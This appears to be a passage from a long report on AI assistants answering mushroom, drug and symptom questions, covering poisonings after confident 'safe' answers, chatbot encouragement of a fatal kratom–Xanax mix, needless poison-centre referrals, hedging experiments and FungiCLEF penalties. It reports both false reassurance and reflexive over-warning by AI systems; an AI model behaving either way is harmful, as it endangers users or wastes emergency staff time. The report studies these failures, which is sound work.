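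Belgium's poison centre noticed a similar pattern a year earlier. Its *Rapport Annuel 2025* divides the calls prompted by AI into those where the referral was very appropriate, those with no risk of poisoning, and those from people who wanted an expert to confirm what they had read, but it doesn't give a number for any group. The centre's total calls grew by only 1.33% that year, so the effect can't have been as large as in France.

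A needless call mainly uses up staff time. The Marseille centre receives 40 calls an hour between 6.30 and 10 p.m., and one clinician covers the night. Emergency doctors use the same line when they need an antidote for a patient in a coma. Two doctors have left the Paris centre, and the French association of poison centres has asked the health ministry for €2 million a year to cope.

The earlier calculation counted only the caller's time, valued at $10, as the cost of ringing a poison centre, so a call was worthwhile if the chance of a deadly species was above 0.0014%. Suppose that one needless call in 10,000 delays another caller long enough to raise a patient's chance of dying by five percentage points. This adds about $70 to the expected cost of each call and raises the threshold to about 0.011%. It is still sensible to ring about a doubtful mushroom that someone has swallowed, but not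 about the yoghurt, and an assistant that recommends ringing about the yoghurt lengthens the wait for people who may have been poisoned.

The centres are considering a recorded message that would ask callers without symptoms to ring back during office hours. This could be dangerous for someone who has eaten a death cap and still feels well, so the message would have to make an exception for wild mushrooms. It would be better if assistants stopped sending people with harmless questions to the line. Marseille's poison centre says that Google, Mistral and the makers of ChatGPT and Claude have not yet replied to a letter asking for improvements.

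Referral to a poison centre prevents some unnecessary hospital visits. The centre at UVA Health in Virginia helps more than 90% of callers without sending them to a clinic, according to Drummond in *Instead of AI, Try Poison Control*.

### People who trusted a wrong answer

The most detailed account of a recent mushroom poisoning after an AI answer comes from Wuhan. During the Dragon Boat holiday in June 2026, a family went to the hills near the city and picked mushrooms that looked like edible termite mushrooms. They uploaded a photograph to an AI tool, and its answer was that the mushrooms were non-toxic and edible. All three people who ate them were vomiting within an hour. The mother made her nine-year-old son vomit by giving him salt water, after which he seemed better and fell asleep.

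Before dawn the family's symptoms became much worse. Doctors at Zhongnan Hospital diagnosed the boy with amatoxin poisoning and acute liver failure, and he spent eight days in intensive care before recovering. The mushrooms were *Amanita fuliginea*, a deadly relative of the death cap. This account comes from *AI判定蘑菇有没有毒靠谱吗？* (新浪极客前线, 2026), a self-published article on the Chinese portal Sina that draws on other news reports. It adds that nearly 30% of China's mushroom poisonings follow identification by AI or by folk methods such as boiling the mushrooms with silver. The article gives no source for this figure, which can't be used as a rate for AI because it also includes folk methods.

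In July a family of three in Guizhou also fell ill after an AI tool called their wild mushrooms non-toxic, according to 张. Drummond describes an older man in Japan who grilled mushrooms an AI had called edible and began vomiting within 30 minutes. In all three cases the AI gave a clear answer and people acted on it.

The case of a man who used Doubao, a Chinese chatbot from the owner of Douyin, is less clear. He ate a poisonous mushroom and suffered acute kidney failure. The OECD's *AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China*, another AI-written summary, states that Doubao misidentified the mushroom but gave him explicit warnings. 董碧辉 (2026), in *AI辨菇，当心一键中毒*, a commentary in the Zhejiang Daily, mentions the misidentification but no warnings. A vice-president of Douyin responded that AI was still developing and its answers about personal safety were for reference only.

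Both versions could be true. In Quesma's test, chatbots often misidentified a poisonous mushroom as an edible one and then advised against eating it. If Doubao did that, the man received two conflicting messages and followed the wrong one. Whether the warning should have been enough depends on where it appeared and how it was worded, and neither source gives the wording.

千龙网's *用AI鉴别毒蘑菇，结果人进了ICU……AI为啥会掉链子？* (2026) may be a second report of the same poisoning. It describes a man in Zhejiang who went into intensive care with kidney failure and muscle breakdown after an unnamed AI tool identified his mushrooms as safe. A list of incidents compiled from news stories could easily count the same man twice.

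Some harmful answers are to questions that a safety tester might never think to ask. A 60-year-old man in Washington state wanted to remove table salt (sodium chloride) from his diet. Drummond writes that ChatGPT told him sodium bromide was a good replacement. Bromide builds up in the body and disturbs the nervous system. According to his doctors' case report in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, he took sodium bromide for three months and then came to hospital convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him.

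The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an older version of the chatbot what could replace chloride, it included bromide in its answer and said that the context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the man may have received a correct answer about chemistry and used it as advice about food. A follow-up question about whether he planned to eat it could have prevented the mistake.

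In the most serious case, a 19-year-old in California died after combining kratom, a plant product with opioid-like effects, and Xanax, a sedative. Drummond writes that ChatGPT had assured him the combination would "smooth out" his high and make him feel less sick, but the drugs slowed his breathing until his brain ran out of oxygen. His death led to a lawsuit against OpenAI.

This case differs from the mushroom cases because the young man already intended to take a risk. A flat refusal would not have warned him that these two drugs together can stop a person breathing. The assistant needed to give him that warning and find out whether he had already taken either drug. Encouragement was worse than a refusal or a warning because it presented the second drug as a remedy for the effects of the first.

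### A needless ambulance and a discarded crab

False alarms rarely reach the news. Public Citizen's report describes one that its writer experienced in November 2019. He picked honey mushrooms in Pennsylvania after identifying them with books, websites and an app called Seek. The mushrooms were edible, but his stomach felt odd after he ate them, and he began reading about the funeral bell, a deadly mushroom that grows in the same places. His heart raced, he fell over, and he called an ambulance. By the time he saw a doctor, he felt more embarrassed than ill. He had suffered a panic attack, perhaps along with the mild indigestion that undercooked honey mushrooms can cause.

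No AI raised that alarm, but an assistant could easily have done so if he had described his symptoms. It could also have helped by asking when he had eaten, because his symptoms began too soon after the meal to be typical of amatoxin poisoning. The best advice would still have been to ring the poison centre, which might have made the ambulance unnecessary.

An AI warning may have prevented a poisoning in Hong Kong. 千龙网 reports that a woman surnamed Yang noticed an unfamiliar small crab in a seafood dish her family had already cooked. She looked it up with an AI tool, which identified it as a highly toxic reef crab, and she threw out the whole dish. The article doesn't mention anyone confirming the species. She was right to throw the dish out either way, because the warning may have saved several lives if it was correct, and the family lost only a plate of seafood if it wasn't.

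### What the records leave out

Poison centres don't get reports of meals that an app identified correctly, so the number of poisonings among app users can't show whether using an app is dangerous. In the French data for 2022, app users account for 19 of the 660 meals that caused poisoning, or about 3%. No one has measured what share of all wild-mushroom meals in France involved an app. If it was 3%, app users fell ill about as often as other foragers. If it was 10%, they fell ill about a quarter as often, and if it was 1%, about three times as often.

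Pharmacists had checked 31 of the meals that made people ill and apps had checked 19, but this does not show that pharmacists are more dangerous advisers, because more foragers may have asked a pharmacist. Poison centres could make a fairer comparison by also asking foragers who did not fall ill, such as those who bring their harvest to a mushroom fair, whether they had consulted a pharmacist or an app. Even then, app users may be beginners, who would be at greater risk with any source of advice.

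Most case reports don't indicate what the person would have done without the software. Public Citizen describes an exception, a man in Ohio who needed emergency treatment in 2022 after an app told him that the deadly *Amanita* growing behind his house was safe to eat. He later told a newspaper he was sure he would have left the mushrooms alone without his phone. He is an example of the cautious beginner for whom an app creates the danger, though his memory is not proof, especially after a frightening illness. The Wuhan family might have eaten their mushrooms anyway, since they thought they recognised them.

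It is often equally uncertain what the AI said. Patients summarise conversations from memory, and may not mention a warning they ignored or a detail they never gave the AI. Companies have the full logs but rarely publish them. A user who posts only the alarming sentence on social media can make a careful answer look reckless, and a company spokesperson can do the reverse.

Journalists then select from the remaining cases. They report on a child in intensive care but not on a wasted meal, so published cases contain far more false reassurance than false alarm. Anyone estimating the ratio from news stories would badly underestimate how often assistants frighten people for nothing. The surge in French calls was noticed only because thousands of people with minor alarms rang the same switchboards.

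Despite these gaps, one well-documented poisoning is enough to prove that a failure can happen, and developers can use it to decide which question to add to their tests. The bromide case provided this evidence for dietary substitutes, and the Californian death provided it for drugs taken to relieve the effects of other drugs. Estimating how often each failure happens requires other data.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

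In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a US appeals court considered a false reassurance about mushrooms. Two enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose what to eat, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the book.

The court rejected their claims. Product liability law, which can make a seller pay for a defective product even if the seller wasn't careless, applied to the physical book but not to the ideas in it. Putnam had not been negligent either, because a publisher has no general duty to check the accuracy of what its authors write. The judges worried that such a duty would discourage people from publishing useful information.

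The judges accepted that some information could count as a product. Earlier courts had held makers of faulty aeronautical charts liable, and the judges compared a chart to a compass because both are technical tools that people use directly. They considered the mushroom guide more like a book about how to use a compass. They suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a product, as the charts did.

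An identification app seems closer to the compass than to the book, since it returns a result from the user's photograph much as an instrument gives a reading. A general chatbot is harder to classify, because it writes explanations as a book does but tailors them to one person's question. Its developer also can't use Putnam's best defence. Putnam passed on what others had written, while OpenAI's own system composed the words the Californian read.

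A federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction in 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case brought after a 14-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot killed himself. She allowed product liability claims over defects in the app's design, but not over the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle. Someone suing over drug advice would therefore do better to challenge a design decision, such as releasing a model that tends to agree with its users, than a single false sentence. They would also have to show that the answer caused the death, which raises the same question about what the person would otherwise have done.

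The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Injured people must still show a defect, harm and a causal link, but a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible. If the company doesn't comply, the court can presume that the product was defective. These rules could lead companies to disclose the missing chat logs.

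The directive also weakens the defence that an answer was "for reference only". A company can't use its terms of service to exclude liability to an injured person, and a warning does not by itself make a defective product safe. But a court can reduce the compensation if the victim was also at fault, as someone who ate a mushroom despite a clear warning might be.

European law makes a similar distinction between the compass and the book. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of e-books, from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court applied the previous rules to an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the columnist meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court ruled that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.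 Judges will have to decide whether a chatbot's false assurance of safety is more like that column or a faulty instrument.

Public Citizen wants companies to be liable for such answers, to test high-risk uses before release and to tell users the error rates. Liability would give developers a strong reason to avoid false reassurance, but hardly any reason to avoid false alarms. A poisoned family can sue, but a forager who threw away a good mushroom has no case worth bringing, and neither does a patient who had to wait while the poison centre took a needless call about yoghurt. A developer liable only for poisonings can protect itself by adding the poison centre's number to every answer about food, leaving the centre to pay for handling the calls.

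## Experiments on how people react to warnings and hedges

A developer who adds a warning to every answer may avoid a lawsuit without preventing a single poisoning, because a warning protects only the people who heed it. Most of the earlier calculations assumed that people do what the assistant tells them. Without that assumption, the expected harm from one "safe" answer is

P("safe" is wrong) × P(the person acts on it) × the harm if they do.

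Better wording can reduce harm even if the model is no more accurate, because fewer people may act on its mistakes. Suppose 20 in 10,000 "safe" answers about mushrooms are wrong and 90% of people follow them, so 18 people eat something poisonous. Halving the wrong answers would spare nine of them, and so would wording that made half of the 18 check before eating.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* cites evidence that patients act on medical advice from language models regardless of its quality. Warnings may not stop them, if the Doubao user who ate a poisonous mushroom was warned.

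### How doctors treat drug alerts

For years, hospital software has shown doctors frequent alerts when they prescribe two drugs that interact. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, reports that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of interaction alerts across health systems, with a median of 87%. At a Saudi hospital in 2020, doctors overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts, or 92%, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023).

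Many overrides are sensible. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals between 2009 and 2011. The practices had already screened out many unimportant warnings, and prescribers accepted 40% of the rest. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often and judged 68.2% of these overrides appropriate. The others exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The share of inappropriate overrides may have been lower among prescribers who overrode alerts less often.

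Doctors who override an alert may still take precautions. In the Saudi hospital, the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%). *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* adds that a doctor may override an alert and later stop one of the drugs or order an ECG. But someone at home who ignores "check with your pharmacist" usually has nobody to catch the problem later.

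Doctors are sometimes right to ignore an alert. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, two pharmacists checked 647 alerts, nearly all marked as high severity, and found the content of 17.3% inappropriate. Twenty-eight alerts warned of high potassium because a patient on a drug such as spironolactone was also receiving a product that contained very little potassium. A doctor who has dismissed several of these alerts may also dismiss the vital one about taking spironolactone with co-trimoxazole. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding alerts becomes a habit in this way.

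Fewer alerts can help. The review on shared decision support describes a medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were clinically insignificant. The centre replaced it with a more selective version that produced 75% fewer alerts, and staff accepted this version more readily. If the new version kept all the significant alerts, they rose from 8% of the total to about a third.

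Alerts based on the particular patient may also do better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines alerts about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs. Clinicians accepted 63% of the 2,361 alerts. From the paper's counts, they accepted 96% when the patient had not taken such a drug before but only 40% when the patient had. A past dose without trouble is some evidence that the patient tolerates the drug. Foragers reason the same way about a mushroom that looks like one they have eaten before, but having safely eaten an edible species is no evidence that a death cap is safe.

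The form of an alert may matter more than its rarity. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports results from a hospital that used three levels of alert.

| Alert level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |

Warnings were more common than reminders, yet they stopped prescriptions about 55 times as often. The two also differ in how serious the problem is and probably in how easily a doctor can carry on, so we can't tell from the figures what would happen if the hospital changed only the wording.

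### Crying wolf

Designers of alarm systems usually set a low threshold so that the system misses as few dangers as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the drawback, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Most of the alarms are false, so operators come to trust the system less and respond more slowly or not at all.

A false alarm can do more harm than wasting a meal, because it can make people less likely to heed later warnings. If one needless warning makes a forager one percentage point less likely to heed the next real one, and one forager in 1,000 will ever receive a real warning about a death cap, then at the earlier ratio of 70,500 to 1 the lost caution is equivalent to 0.01 × 0.001 × 70,500, or about 0.7 of a meal. The total loss from a false alarm is then 1.7 meals instead of one, and the ratio falls to about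 41,000 to 1. If each needless warning reduced compliance by ten points, the ratio would fall to about 8,800 to 1. The threshold for mushrooms would still be strict, but a similar correction could change the answer to a question whose ratio starts at ten or 20 to 1.

How much false alarms reduce compliance with warnings is uncertain. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reviews driving-simulator research in which some studies found that drivers obeyed a collision warning less when it gave more false alarms, and others found similar compliance whatever the rate. In one study, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. In the paper's own experiment, participants ignored the warning sounds whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable.

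People seem to forgive a false alarm about a volcano more readily than a failure to warn. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* contrasts two cases. The area around La Soufrière in the Caribbean was evacuated in 1976–77, and later reviewers considered the evacuation justified although the feared eruption never came. The failure to warn people near Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia drew lasting criticism. The paper suggests presenting an alert as a sign of raised risk, because compliance falls most when people read alerts as predictions that keep failing.

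The same applies to mushrooms. Someone who is told a mushroom is poisonous, eats it anyway and stays well has reason to distrust the next warning. If the assistant had instead said "I can't rule out a death cap from this picture", staying well would not have proved it wrong.

### "I'm not sure, but"

How an answer is phrased can greatly affect whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this for dozens of opening phrases. Reliance was 96% for "I am certain it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

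Hedges have a weaker effect when a full answer follows. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was designed to be wrong half the time. For one group, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems". Participants could follow links or search the web.

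The first-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. The impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. An exploratory analysis separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong.

| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
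|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers with no hedges in the set | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person set: answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person set: answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal set: answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal set: answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

When the AI was wrong but began with "I'm not sure, but", 48% of participants gave the wrong answer, compared with 35% of those who had no AI. A hedged false reassurance was therefore worse than no answer. This result is consistent with the stricter tests of abstention, which count "probably edible" as a verdict.

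Hedging some answers didn't make the unhedged ones seem more trustworthy in this experiment. People who saw first-person hedges on half the answers were also more careful with the other half, and impersonal hedges made almost no difference to how people treated the unhedged mistakes. But a system that hedged only one answer in 50 might have a different effect.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so participants could not use them to tell which answers were wrong. Hedges would do more good if an assistant used them mainly when it was mistaken. The first-person hedges also lowered participants' wish to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, which is a commercial drawback.

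The gap between 4% reliance in one experiment and 74.8% agreement in the other is smaller than it looks. People who never saw the AI's answers reached the same conclusion 58.4% of the time, which means much of the agreement did not come from relying on the AI. The AI's answers also gave a detailed explanation and links, which may have outweighed the few words of doubt at the start.

### Longer answers and highlighted words

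An explanation can raise people's confidence in an answer without helping them spot mistakes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) had 301 people judge how likely a model's answer was to be right, using only the text the model had written. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o answered the questions, which were multiple-choice and trivia.

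Steyvers and colleagues compared those judgments with the models' internal confidence, the probability each model assigned to its own answer. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the models' confidence was higher for the right one about 75–78% of the time, while people's confidence was higher for it only 59–60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The models therefore contained useful information about their own errors that their ordinary prose did not convey. On the multiple-choice questions, people also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

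Long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) raised people's confidence more than short ones (34 words), but people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, an experiment with 308 people, likewise found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Providing sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers.

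People's estimates were closer to the truth when the wording matched the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues found this by selecting the cases in which "I am not sure" happened to accompany low confidence and "I am sure" high confidence. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model. A forager has an easier task, because they can leave a doubtful mushroom alone without identifying it.

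More detailed signals of doubt can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions along with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw the uncertain words highlighted in red. A control group saw no scores.

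Highlighting words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The diagram reduced checking. Participants opened links for 31.8% of questions instead of 55.7%, and searched the web for 24.7% instead of 34.2%. Final answers were no more accurate with the highlighting, the diagram or the single score. People may have assumed that the parts of the answer without a warning colour were confirmed, although the model's scores were not reliable enough to justify that. A green "high confidence" label on the cap in a photograph of a mushroom could give the same false reassurance if the feature needed to identify it was under the soil.

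### The vanishing disclaimer

Chatbots used to say much more often that they were not doctors. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common medical questions to models released from 2022 to 2025, three times each.

| Year of release | Answers with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-3.5 Turbo only) | 26.3% |
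| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included no disclaimers. Across all the years, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, but in only 4.8% of those about emergencies and 2.5% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake could do the most immediate harm. For medical images, the paper reports that the rate fell from 19.6% to 1.05%. The 1.05% figure can't be an average of the four models from 2025, because one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, included a disclaimer in at least 26% of its answers about each kind of image.

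These figures cover only explicit statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". Sharma and colleagues did not count "I suggest you consult your physician", so a model could have kept its referrals while dropping its disclaimers. They finished testing in April 2025, before the models people use now came out. Quesma's mushroom test in September 2026 showed that some newer models still warn readily when the danger is obvious, but it doesn't show how often they add a disclaimer to an answer about tablets.

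Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the case is. Adapting the disclaimer matters more than how often it appears, because standard disclaimers appear to do little. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study with 52 participants, people generally trusted financial and medical advice even when it came with a disclaimer. Some trusted the system more because they took the disclaimer as a sign that it was honest and aware of its limits.

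A more detailed warning can lower trust in AI. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 Americans to see either the usual small notice that AI can make mistakes or a series of cards, each describing one risk with an example. Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with the notice and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Adding an explanation of how language models work had no clear further effect.

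The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. That score was 3.97 with the notice and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone who trusts an assistant less in general may doubt "keep taking your apixaban" as much as "that mushroom looks fine", though only the doubt about the mushroom is useful. The experiment also measured opinions, not behaviour. Participants had to rate the importance of every card, so they gave the cards far more attention than people usually give a line of text under a chat window.

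### When the public asks a chatbot about symptoms

The largest experiment on what people do with medical answers from chatbots took place in Britain. Researchers led by the University of Oxford worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They asked 1,298 people to name the likely condition and choose what to do, such as seeing a GP or calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a web search or the National Health Service website. The figures below come from The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients*.

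| | Right condition | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group. They identified the condition about 60 percentage points less often than the models alone did, but chose the right action only about 12 points less often. Better communication could have improved the choice of action only modestly, because the models alone chose wrongly in more than four cases out of ten. The published totals combine people who would have waited too long with people who would have gone to hospital needlessly, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of false reassurance.

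The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) gives three reasons for the poor results. People didn't know which details the model needed, small changes in wording produced very different answers, and the replies mixed good and bad advice that people couldn't tell apart. Two participants described the same bleed on the brain. One wrote of a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly told them to go to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible" and was told to lie down in a dark room.

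A doctor would have asked more questions to close the gap between what patients first say and what a clinician needs to know, which *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the preformulation gap. The paper cites an older study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Details that patients volunteer can also mislead a model. In borderline cases in the ChatGPT Health test, the odds of a changed recommendation were 11.7 times as high when family or friends played down the symptoms (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

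The Oxford participants acted out a scenario and used models that are now old. Real patients know their own symptoms better and have more reason to be careful, but they may also be frightened or in too much pain to type. The trial is good evidence that a model's score on written cases can greatly overstate how well it will help its users, but it doesn't measure the gap for today's assistants.

### One hedge for everyone, or a few specific ones

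A developer who wants to reduce the harm from wrong "safe" answers could attach the same hedge to every "safe" answer, or attach a specific hedge only where there is a reason for doubt. The numbers in the following comparison are assumptions, because no experiment has measured them for mushrooms.

Suppose an assistant tells 10,000 people that their mushroom is safe, and 20 of the answers are wrong. With no hedge, 90% of people eat the mushroom. If every answer ends with "AI can make mistakes, so please check", 85% do. If the assistant instead includes a specific doubt in 200 of the answers, such as "the base of the stem is hidden, and a death cap would look the same from above", 45% of the people who read those answers eat the mushroom. Those 200 answers include 12 of the 20 wrong ones.

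| Policy | People who eat a poisonous mushroom | People who throw away an edible one |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 18 | 998 |
| Same hedge on every answer | 17 | 1,497 |
| Specific hedge on 200 answers | 12.6 | 1,083 |
| Specific hedge on 200 answers, and everyone trusts the rest | 13.4 | 103 |

The specific hedge prevents more poisonings than the universal one and wastes fewer meals, so it is better however we weigh a poisoning against a wasted meal. The last row covers the case where people take the absence of a hedge as a guarantee. Even then, fewer people are poisoned than with the universal hedge.

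This advantage depends on the model hedging the answers that are wrong. To prevent more poisonings than the universal hedge, the specific hedge has to cover at least 11% of the mistakes, or 27% if everyone trusts the unhedged answers. Hedging 200 answers at random would cover only 2% of the mistakes.

The universal hedge could still be the better choice if more people heeded it. If it persuaded 40% of them not to eat the mushroom, 12 people would be poisoned, slightly fewer than with the specific hedge, but 3,992 edible mushrooms would go to waste. That would be worthwhile only if one poisoning were at least 4,850 times as bad as a lost meal, and by the earlier estimate a death cap poisoning is. A short experiment could easily find such a strong effect, because participants are seeing the hedge for the first time. Kim's participants answered eight questions in about 20 minutes, whereas a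 doctor may have been dismissing alerts for years. A developer would have to follow the same users for months to find out whether they still read the hedge.

A hedge may also be too weak for the answers that most need one. In the example, 200 mushrooms prompted a specific doubt, and 12 of them (6%) were poisonous. Even at a ratio of only 100 to 1, that rate is six times the reassurance threshold, so a model that could pick out those 200 cases should not have called the mushrooms safe, even with a hedge.

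## Training experiments with unequal penalties

If a model calls a mushroom safe when the chance of poisoning is 6%, the developer has to change how it turns probabilities into answers, because rewording the hedge won't solve the problem. One way is to penalise some mistakes more heavily than others. Researchers have done this with some success for mushroom photographs. Experiments with language models are less advanced, because most of them penalise every wrong answer equally.

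### One hundred points for a missed poison

In 2024 the organisers of FungiCLEF, an annual contest for software that identifies fungi, gave entrants 177,170 finds from the Atlas of Danish Fungi to train their programs on, with details such as habitat and date. On one of the three tracks, a program received 100 penalty points for identifying a poisonous mushroom as an edible one and 1 point for the reverse. It received no penalty for confusing two edible species or two poisonous ones.

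*Overview of FungiCLEF 2024* (Picek, Šulc and Matas) reports a best score of 0.072, from a team called upupup. The organisers' baseline, a standard image classifier, scored 0.651. The paper's formula adds up the penalties, but scores this small must be averages per find. Very different mistakes can produce the same average, as the two extreme cases show.

| | Average penalty | If every error was a false alarm | If every error was a missed poison |
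|---|---|---|---|
| upupup | 0.072 | 7,200 per 100,000 finds | 72 per 100,000 finds |
| Baseline | 0.651 | 65,100 per 100,000 finds | 651 per 100,000 finds |

The winning program could have scored 0.072 by raising false alarms for 7.2% of finds and never missing a poisonous mushroom, or by missing 72 poisonous mushrooms per 100,000 finds and raising no false alarms. It could also have missed 36 and raised 3,600 false alarms per 100,000 finds.

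Results from the year before help to narrow this down. Picek, Šulc and colleagues, in *Overview of FungiCLEF 2023*, give both error rates for four teams under the same penalties. The winner scored 0.153, calling 5.31% of the poisonous mushrooms edible and 2.05% of the edible ones poisonous. Those three numbers fit together only if about 2.5% of the finds were poisonous, and the other teams' results imply the same share. (One sentence in the overview swaps the two error rates, but the swapped version doesn't reproduce the scores.)

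If the share was similar in 2024, upupup missed at most 72 of every 2,500 poisonous mushrooms, or 2.9%. A mushroom it called edible then had at most about a 0.07% chance of being poisonous. That is well below the 1% threshold for a ratio of 100 to 1 and close to the earlier threshold for an average poisonous mushroom in France, but about 50 times the threshold for a death cap.

The standard baseline classifier looks much worse by this measure. It did only a third better than a program that warned about every find without using the photograph, which would have scored about 0.975. One team scored 1.604, worse than warning about every find, though it had technical trouble with its entry and did far better after the deadline.

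Two of the leading teams changed how the program chose its final answer. An ordinary classifier names the most likely species, even if that species is edible and the mushroom has a 10% chance of being poisonous. The expected penalty for that answer is 10 points, compared with 0.9 for naming a poisonous species. Team upupup grouped the poisonous species together and used the expected penalty to decide when to name one.

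Wolf, Thelen and Beyerer (2024) came second on this track with 0.081 and won the competition overall. Their program re-ranks its list of likely species so that it can't name an edible one when there is a significant chance that the mushroom is poisonous. They also trained it to recognise the genus. Together, these changes made the program more accurate overall and less likely to miss a poisonous mushroom. Because the re-ranking is a separate step, an app that already calculates probabilities could probably add something similar without retraining its image model.

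The penalties were crude. The organisers treated every species that wasn't poisonous as edible, so mistaking a death cap for a woody bracket fungus carried the full 100 points, even though nobody would eat the bracket fungus. Missing a death cap also carried the same penalty as missing a mushroom that causes a day of vomiting. A developer could fix both faults by setting a separate penalty for each pair of species.

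*Overview of FungiCLEF 2025* (2025) describes a contest with a different aim, recognising rare species from very few photographs. It attracted 74 teams, compared with seven the year before. The winner's top five guesses included the right species for 78.9% of finds. Recognising rare species could save lives, but under top-five accuracy, missing a death cap lowers the score no more than missing a harmless brittlegill.

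### Why guessing pays

Developers often train language models on questions with known answers, giving one point for a right answer and none for anything else. Training then makes higher-scoring responses more likely. Under this scoring rule, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. According to *UtilityBench*, Adam Kalai and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2026 that tests scored by accuracy encourage guessing in the same way, and so encourage models to make things up.

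Stating a penalty in the question does little to undo this. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old, that a right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0 and a wrong answer would lose up to 100. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained at any penalty, although they got between 6% and 36% wrong. With a 100-point penalty, even a 6% error rate means an average loss of about five points per question.

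In one case, a DeepSeek model reasoned that a maths problem was ambiguous, concluded that "I don't know" was the safest reply and wrote it down, but then gave a wrong answer. Penalties did make GPT-4o somewhat more cautious on graduate-level science questions. It abstained on 5% of them without a penalty and on 21% when a mistake would lose 100 points.

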